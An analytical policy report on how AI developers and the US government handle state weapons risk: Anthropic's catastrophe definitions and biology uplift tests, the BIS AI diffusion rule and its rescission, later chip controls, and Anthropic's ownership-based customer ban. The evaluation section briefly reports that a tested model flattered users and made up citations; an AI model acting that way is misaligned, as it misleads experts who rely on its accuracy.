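Anthropic's definitions of catastrophe have varied. In 2023 the company defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic handles the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. For legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's. Its proposal would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

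All of these definitions are based on deaths and damage, which makes them hard to apply to state weapons programs. A government may build a weapon and keep it for decades without using it. Possessing biological weapons violates arms control treaties even if they are never used, but a developer using a definition of catastrophe has to estimate the chance that someone will release them. Anthropic made such an estimate in February 2026. It reasoned that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt to design an unprecedented weapon, success in developing it, and then deliberate or accidental release. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

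### Testing uplift to expert teams

A direct test of the 2025 threshold would compare the progress of a government-sized weapons team using a model with that of a similar team without it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that used individual experts and question sets instead.

In one trial, designed by the consulting firm Deloitte, PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures per protocol would rule out the dangerous level of ability, and the average was 5.6. In a second trial, PhD-level experts wrote detailed reports on new biological workflows. No report worried all of the experts who assessed it, though some worried some of them.

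Specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity also spent two days discussing the invention and design of bioweapons with the model. They generally found it useful because it summarized literature well and quickly produced many ideas. But it did not consistently offer insights beyond the published science, and it flattered users, made up citations and was poor at distinguishing valuable ideas from implausible ones.

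The automated tests were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, compared with 0.14 for human PhDs. It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six. It scored 0.615 on a set of difficult analytical problems in bioinformatics, slightly above the human baseline of 0.573.

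Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help to actors who already had sufficient resources, and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It admitted that it had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to such actors. The human trials support its conclusion better than the automated scores do, but they measured what individuals could write down. A state program has laboratories, colleagues who catch errors, and years to recover from failures, so five critical failures in a written protocol might only delay it, even if they stopped a lone scientist.

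In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That finding would have been hard to reconcile with some of the earlier wording. A model reached the 2025 threshold if it could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programs. It reached the version 3.0 threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams, though only toward weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the wording that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, the company can report that a model significantly helps a well-resourced team, the kind of actor it feared, and still place the model below the threshold, as long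 as the model cannot replace the rare specialist. The new wording may well describe the real bottleneck better.

The finding also matters for theft, because a thief obtains the model without its safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of its security standard, reasoning that its model at the time would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning no longer clearly applies to Mythos 5.

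In August Anthropic published a second Risk Report. Webull, an investment platform, reported that Anthropic was now acting as though its models could significantly help relevant threat actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, but still did not say that the models could replace the scarce expertise needed for new weapons of this kind.

Some state work falls outside the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, has tested models on simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development and found consistent progress. The company has also reported misuse of its models in surveillance and conventional weapons development. Governments do much of both, and an intelligence agency might gain more from a frontier model than a secret bioweapons laboratory would.

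### Should a threshold name states?

Neutral wording has clear advantages. It covers a secret program in a friendly country, a private group and a government that nobody suspects. It does not need revising after a coup, a treaty or an American election. It also suits the safeguards, because developers often cannot tell where a request really comes from, and a filter that blocks dangerous virology has to work anyway. A company that published a list of suspected weapons programs would be making intelligence judgments it is poorly placed to defend.

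The objection is that nobody can test for uplift to a "state program" without knowing what the program can already do. For example, one government might have skilled microbiologists but never have managed to spread an agent effectively, while another might have good engineers but few biologists. A model that explains aerosols well would help the first government much more than the second. An average "moderately resourced" program may resemble neither, so a test built around it could miss the help that matters to each.

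Anthropic's footnote about money and recent PhDs partly meets this objection, because evaluators can recruit people who match its description. They could also specify equipment, time and existing knowledge without naming a country. A profile based on a real program would be more realistic, but its value would come from the details, and a government could give those to evaluators without publishing whose program they describe.

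Even a detailed profile depends on assumptions about what holds weapons builders back. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and struggle to write down, and that inadequate benchmarks add to a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If they are right, the gap between an amateur and a state program is smaller than the thresholds imply, and evaluators may learn less about either from tests with junior scientists than they hope.

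Country names are more useful for security, where defenders need to know which hackers to expect and how skilled they are. Companies may also already name countries in work that the public does not see. Anthropic keeps a list of specific weapons capabilities of concern. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. Its current policy also allows it to redact Risk Reports to comply with national security restrictions. A company can therefore publish a neutral threshold and still have particular governments in mind when it designs its tests and defenses.

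## The AI diffusion rule's three country tiers and their rescission in 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the US government sorted every country into groups, which no safety framework does. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also required one for the weights of the most capable closed models, the first US export control on AI models, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). BIS relaxed these requirements for some countries and kept them strict for others.

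The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), but BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline.

### The reasons BIS gave

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that China wanted to use AI trained on such chips to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. BIS based these older rules on the assumption that even a few chips could help a hostile military. The diffusion rule targeted quantities large enough to train a frontier model, so it also covered countries that the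 United States did not consider hostile.

BIS worried most about diversion, in which chips or weights sold to a harmless buyer end up with a dangerous one. It cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It considered weights even riskier, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

In the rule, BIS also warned that advanced models could support military and intelligence work and help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons cheaply. It cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI might lower the barriers to such weapons for states as well as non-state actors. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet about the rule, listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and surveillance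 among the dangers, and asserted that "countries of concern" were already using AI, some of it American, in this way.

BIS defined countries of concern as Macau plus Country Group D:5, the list of countries under U.S. arms embargoes, and used that definition to decide which states should not obtain the most advanced models. A country list is also poorly suited to one of the stated dangers. It may keep chips from a government, but an amateur in Lyon can ask a chatbot about nerve agents without having any chips.

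### The three tiers

Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the result as three tiers of countries.

The top tier consisted of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Some sources count 19 because BIS's list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), also includes the United States. The United States was included so that American companies could pass several of the rule's tests, which required a company to have its headquarters in a listed country.

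The bottom tier was Group D:5 and Macau, about 25 destinations. It included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, DR Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

The middle tier covered the other roughly 150 countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Portugal. The rule divided the European Union, placing ten of its 27 members in the top tier.

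| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners and the United States | No license for companies headquartered in the tier, if they certify compliance | No license for companies headquartered in the tier, if they meet security conditions |
| Middle tier | License or special status needed above a small annual amount; caps on the total | Presumption of denial for local companies |
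| Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

### Caps, exceptions and the headquarters test

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip in early 2025, scores about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. The conversions into H100s below use the 15,800 figure.

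A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license, though the seller had to obtain a certificate from the buyer and send it to BIS. Above that amount, the seller needed a license, and BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for the country reached a total of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) from 2025 through 2027. Beyond that cap, BIS would refuse licenses. A government that gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent.

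Large operators could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS has vetted in advance. A company from the middle tier could seek this status for one country at a time. Its allowance in each country was to start at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rise to 320,000 in 2027. This allowance did not count against the national cap. BIS chose these figures to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the computing clusters needed at the frontier.

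Companies from top-tier countries could seek a universal status that let them build data centers in many countries under a single authorization. Companies with this status had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The restrictions depended on where a company or its ultimate parent was headquartered, as well as on where the chips were located. A Chinese-owned data center in Germany faced the same presumption of denial as one in China. An Indian company with a data center in Germany could not use the exemption for the top tier. This test made the rule harder to evade through subsidiaries, but it required exporters to find out who ultimately owned their customers.

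### A data center in Portugal

Suppose a Portuguese company had planned a data center with 20,000 H100s outside Lisbon in the summer of 2025, and BIS was enforcing the rule.

The chips would come to about 316 million TPP. The company would need almost twelve years to buy them under the exception for small orders, so its supplier would apply for a license and attach a purchase order. BIS would presume that it should approve the application, but the project would use 40 percent of Portugal's cap through 2027. If a second Portuguese company then wanted 35,000 H100s, the two projects together would exceed the cap, and BIS would deny the excess unless Portugal had obtained a higher cap by giving assurances to the US government.

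The company could instead apply for validated status, which at that time would have allowed it up to 80,000 H100s in Portugal. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, it would have to meet the security standards the US government sets for sensitive cloud services, disclose its dealings with companies from Group D:5 and report its customers to BIS twice a year. Its core server areas could have no windows, and it would need either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

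An American cloud company with universal status could build on the same site without using Portugal's cap. To stay within the 7 percent limit, it would need worldwide computing power equal to at least 286,000 H100s. Only a few companies were near that size, so the rule favored the largest American cloud providers over local ones.

The owner's nationality would also affect which models the data center could run. An American owner that met the security conditions could store the weights of a controlled American model in Portugal, but BIS would presumptively deny a Portuguese owner's license application. Portuguese customers could use the model in either case, because the rule did not restrict access through apps and APIs.

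### The control on model weights

The rule created a new entry in the US list of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

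BIS gave two reasons for presuming denial. Losing the weights even once could give an actor such as a terrorist organization permanent use of all of the model's capabilities, and further copying would be hard to stop. Whoever held the weights could also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. In their safety frameworks, developers give much the same reasons for protecting their weights from theft. BIS went further by also restricting otherwise lawful transfers and tying those restrictions to named countries.

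The control had two large exceptions. It did not apply to weights that a developer had published, or to modest further training of them, and it did not apply to any closed model that would take less computation to match than the best published model. The threshold would therefore rise with the best open model. A strong enough release from a Chinese company would have exempted some closed American models, because BIS saw no point in restricting weights when anyone could download equally good ones.

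Under the rule, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over large closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export law, which covered nearly all chips used to train models that large.

The nationality of a developer's own staff mattered much less. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the top tier from the license requirement for deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could work with controlled weights without a license. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, by contrast, excluded all foreign nationals.

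### What the tiers measured

For the top tier, BIS looked for governments that had acted to prevent diversion, and for an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. These criteria don't obviously explain why Spain made the top tier and Portugal did not. Both belong to the EU and NATO, and Portugal is not known for smuggling chips to China. The criteria were broad enough for commercial importance, intelligence ties and diplomacy to influence the choice, though BIS did not present the list that way.

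The middle tier had no entry requirements, so it included very different countries. Switzerland, which has no weapons of mass destruction, had the same default caps as Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. The nine countries that have nuclear weapons, or that experts believe have them, were split evenly across the tiers: the United States, Britain and France in the top tier; India, Israel and Pakistan in the middle; and China, Russia and North Korea at the bottom. The bottom tier also included Haiti and the Central African Republic, though nobody suspects either of having a nuclear program.

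The tiers therefore roughly reflected how much the US government trusted each country's government to safeguard chips, combined with the existing arms embargoes. A hostile weapons program was one of several reasons for distrust. BIS dealt with weapons work through separate end-use rules, which applied in every tier. For example, buyers in both France and Malaysia had to promise not to pass their chips to a prohibited weapons project.

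This is evidence against the claim that access restrictions determine which states' programs count as adversary programs, at least if the claim requires a list drawn up for that purpose. It gives some support to a looser version, because the government placed weapons of mass destruction and "countries of concern" in the same argument and listed the countries. But BIS did not restrict apps and APIs, which are what the developers' lists cover. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, all of which were in the bottom tier, and the diffusion rule would not have stopped it.

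### Companies and foreign governments respond

American technology companies had warned before publication that the rule would harm them, according to National Law Review. Nvidia, which sells most of the affected chips, objected most strongly. On the day of the announcement, its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia had an interest in selling to the middle tier, but its argument was still serious, because countries that could not buy enough American chips had a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve.

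Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. In April 2025 it asked the government to spend more on enforcement and to lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could get without a license, because smugglers might split large purchases into many small ones. It also suggested letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so the rule threatened its revenue much less than Nvidia's.

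In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI action plan, OpenAI suggested keeping three tiers but changing their membership. The top tier would have been much larger, open to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles". The middle tier would have held countries that had failed to prevent the diversion of chips or American intellectual property. The bottom tier would have consisted of China and a small group of countries aligned with its Communist Party, which would have had no access to what OpenAI called democratic AI.

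OpenAI's version is easier to justify to an ally such as Portugal because it puts a country in the middle tier only if that country has a record of failure. Its bottom tier is vaguer than BIS's because it depends on a political judgment about alignment with the Chinese Communist Party rather than on arms embargoes, which are public record. Neither scheme used weapons programs as the test for tier membership.

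The European Commission objected to the rule's division of EU members between tiers. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They also had a practical reason to object, because the EU is a single market and a company in Warsaw can rent computing power from one in Frankfurt. Poland, which spends a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member, protested being placed in a lower tier than Germany and France. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also had reason to dislike the caps, since they were planning data centers with far more than 50,000 chips.

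### The rescission

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulation and damaged US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In giving these reasons, BIS did not dispute that chips might be diverted or that AI might help someone build a weapon.

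President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and American companies announced large chip sales to the Gulf during his trip. The timing suggests that the administration most wanted to remove the rule's caps on middle-tier countries. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster likewise saw the rescission as opening up AI cooperation with countries that the rule would have limited.

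BIS did not repeal the rule at once, but it told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements due on May 15 and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Baker McKenzie found no timeline and no indication of what the replacement would contain. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* suggested that the replacement might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way. In late July the regulations still listed the United States and the 18 partners, as CustomsMobile's copy shows. They also still contained the weights control, though BIS was not enforcing it.

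The older controls on China remained in force, and BIS issued new guidance on them the same day it announced the rescission. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents, which cover chips used to train AI models, ways to prevent diversion, and the use of advanced Chinese chips. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* notes that these documents were not regulations but did give exporters "knowledge" in the legal sense, which can create a license requirement that would not otherwise apply.

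In its guidance on diversion, BIS said it had determined that advanced chips were being diverted to China for military-intelligence purposes and for weapons of mass destruction, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. It told exporters to look for warning signs, such as a customer with hardly any online presence or an unknown delivery address. BIS named one state and connected its weapons programs with AI hardware, which neither the company lists nor the safety frameworks do, but its finding concerned chips and not access to models.

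### A gap in the rules on Chinese subsidiaries

Leaving a rule on the books without enforcing it also caused problems. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including subsidiaries in other countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap existed.

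The wording of the diffusion rule probably explains the dispute. Before 2025, a specific provision covered sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned companies in countries to which exports otherwise needed no license. The diffusion rule limited that provision to less powerful chips, because its new worldwide license requirement would cover the rest. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could argue that selling the most powerful chips to these companies no longer required a license. BIS could answer that its policy on Chinese-owned companies had never changed. If the exporters' reading was right, BIS had accidentally loosened its controls on China by abandoning a rule about friendly countries.

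### Policy after the rescission

The administration promoted exports instead of capping them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which let groups of companies seek government support for selling packages of chips, models and applications abroad. The order did not sort countries into tiers, but companies had to name the countries they wanted to sell to and follow existing export controls.

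The administration also loosened the limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls, but it reversed the decision that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue from sales in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming denial, although China remained in Group D:5, a list of countries of concern.

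BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it stated that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on November 19 and removed ECCN 4E091, so the weights of closed models no longer have a control of their own. The new rule kept the diffusion rule's license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

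The November rule comes closest to the replacement that BIS had promised, but it mostly concerns China. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because BIS does not see the same threat in them.

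Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS has done part of what the Remote Access Security Act would do, without waiting for the Senate. The control works through the chips in the data center, so it is still not a general ban on offering a chatbot or an API to people in China.

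The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose these five because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. None of the five is under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected the rule to greatly increase scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers abroad.

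The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and the prospect of close questioning by Congress.

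In September 2025, BIS extended its controls on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own at least half of, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The headquarters test for advanced chips is a separate rule and remains in force.

### The lists that survive

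The table shows what became of the country lists that BIS used for advanced chips.

| List | Basis | Under the diffusion rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group D:5 and Macau | US arms embargo, with Macau added | Presumption of denial | License for chips, and for chips in data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from there |
| Groups D:1 and D:4 | National security and missile technology | Mostly in the middle tier, unless also in D:5 | License for chips, as before 2025 |
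| 18 partners and the United States | Protection against diversion, shared interests | No license for most chip purchases | No longer in use |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Risk of diversion | Middle tier | License for chips, unless the buyer has an American parent |

Group D:4 is the only one of these lists based on a weapons technology. It affects AI chips because BIS added it to the chip controls in October 2023 and the November 2026 rule restored it. Missile programs therefore carry some weight in the surviving lists. A chemical or biological weapons program, however, does not by itself bring a country under the chip controls, because the chip rules do not use D:3, the BIS column for such programs.

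## Anthropic's September 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled companies

BIS's chip controls had covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 2023. Anthropic took a similar step for its models on September 4, 2025, when it announced that it would refuse any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region. Anthropic said that this "includes" majority-owned entities, so the rule can also cover organizations below the 50 percent limit.

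The word "includes" implies that the test is control and that majority ownership is one way to meet it. The ban would presumably also cover a business in which a Chinese company holds 40 percent of the shares and can appoint most of the directors, though Anthropic has not explained how it would judge such a case.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, which draws on the Financial Times, reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and that it covers customers who use Anthropic's models through a cloud service. Taken literally, the rule bars some companies that few people think of as Chinese. Tencent owns all of Riot Games, a video-game studio in Los Angeles, and the Chinese group Geely owns most of the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars.

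### Where the rule is written

Anthropic described the change as an update to its terms of service, but the ownership percentage is hard to find there. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API and business accounts, do not mention ownership in their clauses on use, suspension or export. They require customers to follow a separate Supported Regions Policy and make that policy part of the contract. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect a month after the announcement, require the same of individual users. A binding ownership test would therefore have to come from the regions policy. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* described that policy in one line as the countries and regions where the company offers access, and did not mention owners.

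The commercial terms give Anthropic some means of enforcing the rule. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic may also suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is violating the regions policy, without first proving who owns the customer.

Whether the ban covers individual users is less clear. The announcement refers to companies and organizations, so an engineer in ByteDance's Singapore office who pays for a personal subscription may not be covered, at least outside work.

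### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to cooperate. It cited no statute, but the best-known example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Of Anthropic's reasons, this one best fits a rule based on ownership, because a parent company under pressure from Beijing can give orders to its subsidiary in Singapore.

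Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive stressed the risk of military and intelligence use to the Financial Times. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army adopt AI for uses ranging from underwater drone design to combat decisions. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework do not cover these conventional military uses.

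The other two reasons concern rival companies. Anthropic warned that Chinese-controlled firms could use distillation to advance their own models, and that they could then compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the ban as well as a security argument for it. Its commercial terms already forbid all customers, including American ones, from using its services to train competing models. The ownership rule lets Anthropic turn away some likely offenders in advance, which is useful if distillation is hard to spot among ordinary requests.

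The announcement does not mention weapons of mass destruction or any capability threshold, not even the one for state programs that was then in force. It comes closest in a sentence calling for rigorous testing of AI models for abilities relevant to national security, including abilities that US adversaries could exploit, but Anthropic did not present any test result as grounds for the ban. Unlike a capability threshold, the ban applies equally to Anthropic's weakest and strongest models.

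This weakens the de facto list claim as an account of what Anthropic decided. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the ban would hinder any Chinese weapons program whatever its stated purpose, because the program would be run by the same state that Anthropic is trying to keep out. But a ban adopted purely to protect Anthropic's market would have the same effect.

### Which countries the rule covers

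Anthropic named only China. The Decoder reported that the rule also applies to other countries the United States classes as adversaries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. An AFP report carried by Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), described those three only as countries whose companies already lacked access.

The ban is wider than either report suggests, because the ownership test applies to owners from anywhere not on Anthropic's list of supported countries. As of April 2026, that meant 21 UN members, Hong Kong and Macau. A Kenyan company owned by an Ethiopian bank would be barred, though Ethiopia is not generally considered an adversary of the United States. Meanwhile, companies from Vietnam, a one-party state, and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, can be customers, although their governments can presumably also compel businesses to cooperate. The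 rule therefore only partly matches Anthropic's argument for it, which is about authoritarian governments.

### Calculating who owns a company

Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 20 percent of Lantern, a hypothetical software company in Singapore. A Dutch holding company owns 40 percent, and Lantern's Singaporean founders own the other 40 percent. A Beijing company owns 60 percent of the Dutch holding company. Whether Lantern is more than 50 percent Chinese-owned depends on the method for counting indirect ownership.

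| Method | Chinese ownership of Lantern | Above 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Count direct stakes only | 20 percent | No |
| Multiply stakes along each chain, then add them | 20 + (60 percent of 40) = 44 percent | No |
| Count a majority-owned holding company's stake in full, but keep the Chinese owners separate | 20 percent and 40 percent | No |
| Count a majority-owned holding company's stake in full, then add the Chinese owners together | 20 + 40 = 60 percent | Yes |

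The last method is sometimes less strict than multiplying. If the Beijing company held only 45 percent of the Dutch company, and the Dutch company held 80 percent of Lantern, multiplying would give the Beijing company 36 percent of Lantern. Adding the Shenzhen company's 20 percent would bring Chinese ownership to 56 percent, enough for a ban. Under the last method, the Dutch company would no longer count as Chinese, because no Chinese owner would have a majority of it, and Lantern's Chinese ownership would be 20 percent.

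Anthropic's words "directly or indirectly" rule out the first method. The plural "companies" suggests adding different owners' stakes together, though it may be only a general plural. Neither phrase settles whether to multiply stakes. The broader language about control favors counting a majority-owned holding company's stake in full, because the Beijing company with 60 percent controls how the Dutch company votes all its shares in Lantern. On this reading, Anthropic should refuse Lantern in the original example. In the second example, it should probably accept Lantern, unless the other Dutch shareholders are so scattered that 45 percent is enough to control the holding company.

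Adding owners' stakes together makes the most sense if the owners answer to the same government. The rule's literal wording would also combine a 30 percent Chinese stake with a 25 percent Belarusian stake, even though neither government could control the company alone.

An owner's headquarters matters more than its place of incorporation. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, so its subsidiaries count as Chinese-owned. The percentage test refers only to companies, so it would not cover a Singapore business wholly owned by an individual living in Shanghai. To restrict that business, Anthropic would have to rely on its general language about control.

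### The US government's ownership rules

Three US agencies have written similar rules that apply at 50 percent ownership or more, slightly stricter than Anthropic's "more than 50 percent". The difference matters for joint ventures owned equally by a Chinese and a European company.

| Rule | Owners who count | Does control without half the shares suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | Yes, by its general wording |
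| Treasury's 50 percent rule | People and companies under blocking sanctions | No |
| Justice Department's data-security rule | Six countries of concern, and companies and people tied to them | Only if the department designates the company |
| BIS's Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Organizations on BIS blacklists and certain sanctioned parties | No, but it is a warning sign |

The Treasury's rule is the model for the other two government rules. If sanctioned owners together hold at least half of a company, the sanctions also apply to that company, even if it is not on any list. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, counts a stake held through another company only if sanctioned parties own at least half of that other company. This is the same as the last method in the table of Lantern's owners, except that OFAC's threshold is slightly lower. If both the Shenzhen and the Beijing company were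 under sanctions, Lantern would be too.

The Justice Department's rule is the closest to Anthropic's because it starts from a list of countries. It restricts deals that would give certain foreign companies and individuals access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. ACC's *Protecting Data* (2025) lists the six countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to UW Research's *Covered Persons*, the rule covers foreign companies headquartered in those countries or organized under their laws, companies at least half owned by such parties, and foreign individuals who mainly live there.

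In one example from the Department of Justice (2025), a restricted person owns half of each of two companies, and each of those owns 25 percent of a third. Multiplying the stakes would give this person 25 percent of the third company, but the department counts 50 percent and restricts that company.

Anthropic requires more of itself on control than the department requires of American businesses, which must check who owns a foreign partner but do not have to judge who controls it. The department makes that judgment and publishes a list of names. Anthropic has no such list and would have to investigate control using whatever information its customers provide.

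BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended controls on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, took effect on September 29, 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The main blacklist, the Entity List, names organizations for which American exporters need special licenses. Previously, a listed company's subsidiary was exempt if it was legally separate and not listed itself, and BIS thought this encouraged listed companies to create new firms. In an example BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), a company owned 35 percent by one listed company and 15 percent by another falls under the rule, as does any company it half owns. Exporters were liable even for honest mistakes about ownership, and if they could not determine a listed company's share, they had to resolve the question or seek a license.

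The Entity List is much more closely connected to weapons programs than Anthropic's rule is. BIS created it in 1997 because of concerns about nuclear proliferation and later widened it to other threats to US security and foreign policy. It names particular organizations based on specific facts about them, so it can include a weapons laboratory without including a shopping site in the same city.

The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) described the suspension as part of a trade deal with China. When the bureau extended the suspension into January 2027, it put off considering public comments on the rule. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported that the extension followed a video call between American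 and Chinese trade officials, and that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations at the same time.

The US government was therefore willing to trade away an ownership rule it had called necessary for national security, while Anthropic kept its own rule. Even in force, the Affiliates Rule would probably not have required Anthropic to refuse these customers, because BIS has generally not treated cloud services as exports.

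### Cost and reactions

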